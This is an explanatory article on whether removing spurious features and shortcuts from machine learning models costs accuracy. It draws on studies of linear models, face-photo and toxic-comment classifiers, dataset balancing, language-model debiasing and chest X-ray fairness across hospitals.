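| Value of a | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 |

The spurious feature helps whenever a is between 0 and 4, because a is then closer than zero to the true weight of 2. The learner can't determine whether a is in that range, because every value of a produces the same training example.

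Khani and Liang's general result for linear models is that removing s raises the error if two conditions hold. First, s and y are related in the same direction in the parts of the data that training didn't cover as in the parts it did. Each uncovered part counts according to how much the test cases vary in it. Second, the learner's weight on s is small enough that it doesn't overshoot, which is why a has to stay below 4 in the example.

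Removing a spurious feature s can harm one group and help another, because the effect depends on the test cases. Suppose the truth is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, s is z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the one training case is (1, 0, 0). With s, the learner predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. Its weight for z₂ is exactly right, but its weight for z₃ is further from the truth than the zero it would use without s. Removing s therefore makes predictions worse for a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and better for a group whose members differ mainly in z₃.

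A learner can still use s after the data are balanced so that s no longer predicts y. In another of Khani and Liang's examples, y = z₁ + z₃ and s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The training cases are (1, 0, 0, 0), where y is 1, and (0, 1, 0, 0), where y is 0. Since s is 1 in both cases, it doesn't help predict y. The learner still uses it to keep its weights small, and predicts z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/3 instead of the z₁ it would predict without s.

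| Test case | s | Truth | Without s | With s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| (0, 2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| (0, −2, 1, −4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1, 1, −4) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Khani and Liang use the cases in the top two rows, where s makes the predictions worse. In the bottom two rows, s and y have the same values as in the top two, but s makes the predictions exactly right. So nobody can tell from s and y alone whether removing s will help, however well balanced they are.

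### Who gains and who loses

Khani and Liang also trained classifiers on real data. They trained one small network on 1,000 photographs of celebrities to predict whether each person was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was a separate label for whether the person was wearing earrings. The table shows accuracy for four groups, and its last row gives the results for a remedy called self-training.

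| | All | Neither | Only earrings | Only lipstick | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of photographs | 100% | 52.0% | 3.4% | 28.8% | 15.8% |
| With the earrings label | 83.5% | 85.4% | 33.3% | 79.6% | 95.0% |
| Without it | 82.5% | 82.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% | 84.1% |
| Without it, after self-training | 83.2% | 83.4% | 58.7% | 84.8% | 85.2% |

The one-point fall in overall accuracy combines two larger changes. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 82.5% on photographs where earrings and lipstick went together, and rose from 74.7% to 82.4% on those where they didn't. In this dataset, 68% of photographs fitted the shortcut. If the accuracy rates for the two groups stayed the same, removing the label would raise overall accuracy in a dataset where fewer than about 60% did.

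The network with the label was also fragile. Its accuracy fell to 66.7% when the researchers set each photograph's earrings label to the more misleading value. But the experiment removed only the label, and the earrings were still visible in the photographs, so it is weak evidence about what happens when engineers remove a shortcut from the pictures themselves.

In a second test, Khani and Liang trained a classifier to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia, then replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", with a neutral token. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. On non-toxic comments, the largest accuracy gap between identity terms shrank from 20.5 points to 1.8. For comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on non-toxic comments but fell by 40 points on toxic ones. A moderator who relied on the new classifier would delete fewer non-toxic comments that mention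 gay people but miss many more toxic ones.

Self-training can recover some of the lost accuracy. It works like this:

1. Train a model that uses the spurious feature.
2. Have that model label a large number of new examples.
3. Train a second model, without the spurious feature, on the original labels and the new ones.

In the linear theory, given enough new examples, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first without using s. In the two-feature example, it would learn 2z₁ + a·z₂ directly. It would also make the same mistakes, so with a = −1 it would still predict 1 when the correct value is 4.

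The results on the photographs were better than the theory predicted. Self-training recovered most of the lost point of accuracy while keeping nearly all of the gain for people wearing only earrings. On the comments, it recovered only 0.6 of the 1.1 points. Khani and Liang attribute this to biased labels and to comments that are toxic when they are about one group but not another. For example, annotators had marked "username is gay" as toxic, and accuracy that comes from matching such labels isn't worth keeping.

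Removing one spurious feature also increased reliance on another, as in the UrbanCars experiments. A network with labels for both hair colour and earrings correctly classified 37.0% of the people wearing only earrings. Without the hair colour label, it correctly classified 33.3%.

### Balancing away common sense

In 2021, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed treating every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, because negation or sarcasm can reverse what any word implies. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) replied in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing a dataset so that no single word predicts the label would still leave some shortcuts, and that balancing much further would leave nothing to learn.

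One example uses four two-word reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once in a positive review and once in a negative one, so no single word predicts the label. But a model could memorise the four word pairs, and would then misread "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but it can also remove the rule the system is meant to learn. Suppose the rule is that two digits get the label 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither digit predicts the label by itself, so the data are already balanced for single digits. To balance the pairs too, someone would have to add 01 with the label 0, 11 with the label 1, and so on, until every pair had both labels equally often and no rule was left in the data.

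Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that a perfectly balanced dataset is desirable. By one estimate, a text states only 12% of the information it conveys, and readers fill in the rest with defaults. A reader in 2022 who saw the question "who is the president of the U.S.?" would have answered Joe Biden, without wondering whether it referred to 2019 or to a television series. Other defaults are that people like receiving gifts and that elephants are taller than zebras. All of these have exceptions, so they count as spurious under a strict enough definition, but a model without them could interpret very little text. Schwartz and Stanovsky do see good reason to stop a model from learning defaults that are social stereotypes.

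This is an opinion paper built on toy examples. It shows that total balance destroys the signal but doesn't show that moderate balance does, and Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that removing some correlations improves generalisation. A model finetuned on balanced data may also keep much of the common sense it learned in pretraining.

*Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (2025) provides some evidence from language models about stereotypes, the exception that Schwartz and Stanovsky allowed. It tested four debiasing prompts on questions in Japanese. When a prompt lowered a model's social bias score, the model's accuracy on questions about Japanese cultural common sense tended to fall too, and stronger debiasing tended to lower it more. The models may have failed to distinguish stereotypes from culturally appropriate answers. Removing stereotypes may still be worth the loss of accuracy.

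### Correlations worth removing

If removing every correlation is a mistake, engineers need a way to choose which ones to remove. Eisenstein (2022) used invented restaurant reviews in *Informativeness and Invariance* to show that a correlation's strength is a poor guide to this choice.

Suppose reviewers prefer pizza to sushi, so that 80% of pizza reviews are positive. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review. But changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the sushi was amazing" leaves the review positive, so the word has no effect on the right answer. A model that relied on it would do badly in a city where people prefer sushi.

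Now suppose that half of the positive reviews say "is delicious" and half say "isn't disappointing", while half of the negative ones say "is disappointing" and half say "isn't delicious". "Delicious" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, and so does "isn't". Neither word predicts the sentiment by itself, but changing either one reverses it.

A word can predict the answer without affecting it, and the reverse is also possible. Eisenstein recommends removing correlations with features that don't affect the answer, which requires knowledge of the subject as well as statistics.

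In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) make a similar distinction using two probabilities. A feature's necessity is the probability that changing it would change the label, among examples that have both the feature and the label. Its sufficiency is the probability that adding it would produce the label, among examples that have neither. A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model has to use it together with other words.

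Joshi and colleagues tested whether the harm from removing a cue depends on whether the cue is irrelevant or necessary. They used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, and sentence pairs from MNLI. The irrelevant cue was "!!", which they added to some of the pairs. The necessary cue was word overlap, the shortcut behind many failures on HANS. They erased each cue from the model's internal values in small steps, until a simple classifier could no longer detect it.

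Erasing "!!" barely changed the model's accuracy, but erasing word overlap lowered it a lot, even on the pairs where overlap points to the wrong answer. This makes sense, because nobody can work out whether "the actor paid the doctor" follows from "the doctor paid the actor" without comparing the words. It may also explain some of the traces that Mendelson and Belinkov found in debiased models, since a model has to represent the overlap to reason correctly about overlapping words.

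### A shortcut that helped networks learn

Chou and Hoang reported in *When Data Imbalance Helps* (July 2026) that small networks sometimes learned the true rule only when the training data favoured a shortcut. The networks were transformers, the type behind most language models, and their task was to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest number was odd or even. Changing the largest number from even to odd always changes the answer, so this shortcut is necessary in Joshi's sense but not sufficient.

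The researchers varied how often the shortcut was right in training. They tested each network on 2,048 lists where the shortcut was always wrong, and counted a run as successful if the network got every list right at any check during training. The table shows the share of 30 runs that succeeded. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select which numbers to use.

| Network | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
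|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

When the shortcut is right half the time, the data are balanced and the shortcut doesn't help. The true rule can still be learned from the data, as in Schwartz and Stanovsky's example with two digits, but the two-layer, two-head networks never learned it, though they usually did when the shortcut was right 90% of the time. One-layer networks didn't benefit from the imbalance, and with one head they did much worse.

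Chou and Hoang suggest that a network first learns the shortcut and soon makes almost no errors on the 90% of examples that fit it. Those examples then have little effect on training, and the other 10% drive most further changes to the network. By the end of training, the examples that contradicted the shortcut had about 17 times as much effect on the parameters as the rest in the two-layer, two-head networks. With balanced data, the two sets had about equal effects. A one-layer network may lack the capacity to learn the true rule alongside the shortcut. The measurements fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it by intervening in the training.

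The result may not apply widely. On an easier version with numbers from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in every run with balanced data. On a version that used remainders after division by three, with the largest number again as the shortcut, a one-layer network did best. When Chou and Hoang penalised large weights more heavily, 21 of 30 runs succeeded at the 90% setting, but 15 of those later fell back to nearly the level of the shortcut. They didn't test group-robust training or any other debiasing method. Their experiment shows that balancing data can prevent a network from learning the true rule, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

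### Damage to general ability

Subtracting a bias direction lowered Qwen's scores on general tests by 19 points in one setting and barely lowered Llama's, so a loss of general ability doesn't necessarily come from losing the bias itself. *BiasEdit* (2025) separates the two more clearly by editing stereotypes out of two small language models, with and without a safeguard that penalised damage to ordinary language ability. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often each model preferred a sensible sentence to a nonsensical one.

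| Stereotypes edited | GPT-2 Medium, no safeguard | GPT-2 Medium, safeguard | Gemma 2B, no safeguard | Gemma 2B, safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −52.4 | −8.8 | −29.3 | −4.8 |
| Race | −60.0 | −5.1 | −27.9 | −4.4 |
| Religion | −61.5 | −1.9 | −62.3 | −5.4 |

The extra damage did not make GPT-2 Medium any fairer. Its stereotype scores ended closer to the neutral value of 50% with the safeguard than without it, for all three kinds of stereotype. Most of the loss therefore came from careless editing.

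Papers on other methods report smaller losses. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), the same kind of language score changed by 0.2 to 1.42 points. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) strengthens neurons that help a model recognise bias, instead of suppressing neurons associated with biased answers, and reports that the model kept its language and reasoning abilities. But the language score measures whether a model prefers sense to nonsense, which is an easy test. A model could pass it and still have lost the kind of cultural knowledge that declined in the Japanese study.

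### Fairness at new hospitals

Removing a shortcut should be most useful when conditions change. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, using 3,456 networks trained on chest X-rays from Boston. Networks can infer a patient's age, sex and race from an X-ray and may use them as shortcuts to a diagnosis. The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between groups in the rate of the more dangerous kind of error, such as missing a disease.

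Removing the bias worked well on other X-rays from Boston. Ordinary networks' miss rates for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group-robust training and a method that removes demographic information from a network's internal values both closed the gap with a similar AUC. But when the task was to identify X-rays with no disease, fairer networks had lower average precision, and the reliability of their probabilities differed more between groups.

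Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five datasets from other parts of the United States and from Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate on these datasets, but fairness carried over much less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic they compared, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak.

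For example, one network trained in California wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate on X-rays from there. On the Boston X-rays, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, which created a gap between them.

On average, fairness gaps at new sites were smaller when the researchers chose networks whose internal values revealed the least about patients' demographics than when they chose those with the smallest gaps in Boston. Traces of a demographic shortcut that do no harm at one hospital may still cause problems at another.

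### When removal costs nothing

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, worked out conditions under which removing a shortcut has no cost. The shortcut and the label must have no causal connection, and the image must contain all the evidence about the label apart from the shortcut. Their method first gives each training example the weight

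u = P(y) × P(v) / P(y, v)

where y is the label and v is the shortcut. This makes the two independent in the weighted data. The method then penalises differences between the network's internal values for examples with and without the shortcut.

Makar and colleagues proved that, when the label and the shortcut are independent, the penalty excludes many bad rules but keeps the best one. It can therefore reduce variance without adding bias. Their experiment with bird photographs supports this. When they paired birds and backgrounds at random for training, networks with the penalty outperformed ordinary ones, both on the same random mix and on mixes where the background was informative or misleading.

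A test on medical data used chest X-rays selected so that 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men didn't. The formula gave a woman without pneumonia 21 times the weight of a woman with it. The table shows AUC when sex still predicted pneumonia and when it no longer did.

| Training | Sex still predictive | Sex no longer predictive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
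| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Removing the shortcut probably lost some accuracy where the shortcut still holds, even though the full method beat ordinary training in both columns. The ordinary network did surprisingly badly, so it is a weak baseline. With this mix of patients, ranking them by sex alone would give an AUC of about 0.86, and a well-trained network that combined sex with signs of disease should do better than that. The debiased network reached 0.85.

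Adding the penalty to the weights is a fairer comparison. It raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.75 when sex stopped being predictive, and caused almost no loss when sex was still predictive. Without the weights, the penalty was much less effective. It pushed the network to represent women and men similarly even though pneumonia was far more common among the women in the data, which could suppress real signs of the disease.

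Removing a bias therefore loses the least accuracy when the removed feature, like "!!", has no effect on the right answer and the features that do affect it are left intact. There must also be enough data to learn those features. In a Khani and Liang experiment where one handwritten digit was a shortcut for another, removing the shortcut reduced accuracy less as the training set grew. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) shows why ignoring a purely spurious feature can improve accuracy when the feature's link to the label changes between training and use, as when books are rare in the training reviews but common in use. If the link never changes, ignoring the feature may only reduce accuracy.

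A feature that should be removed from one task can be worth keeping in another. Sex predicted pneumonia in Makar's data only because of how the researchers had selected the patients, but it directly affects the risk of breast cancer. For such diseases, Yang and colleagues recommend matching a network's reliance on sex to the true effect of sex instead of removing that reliance.
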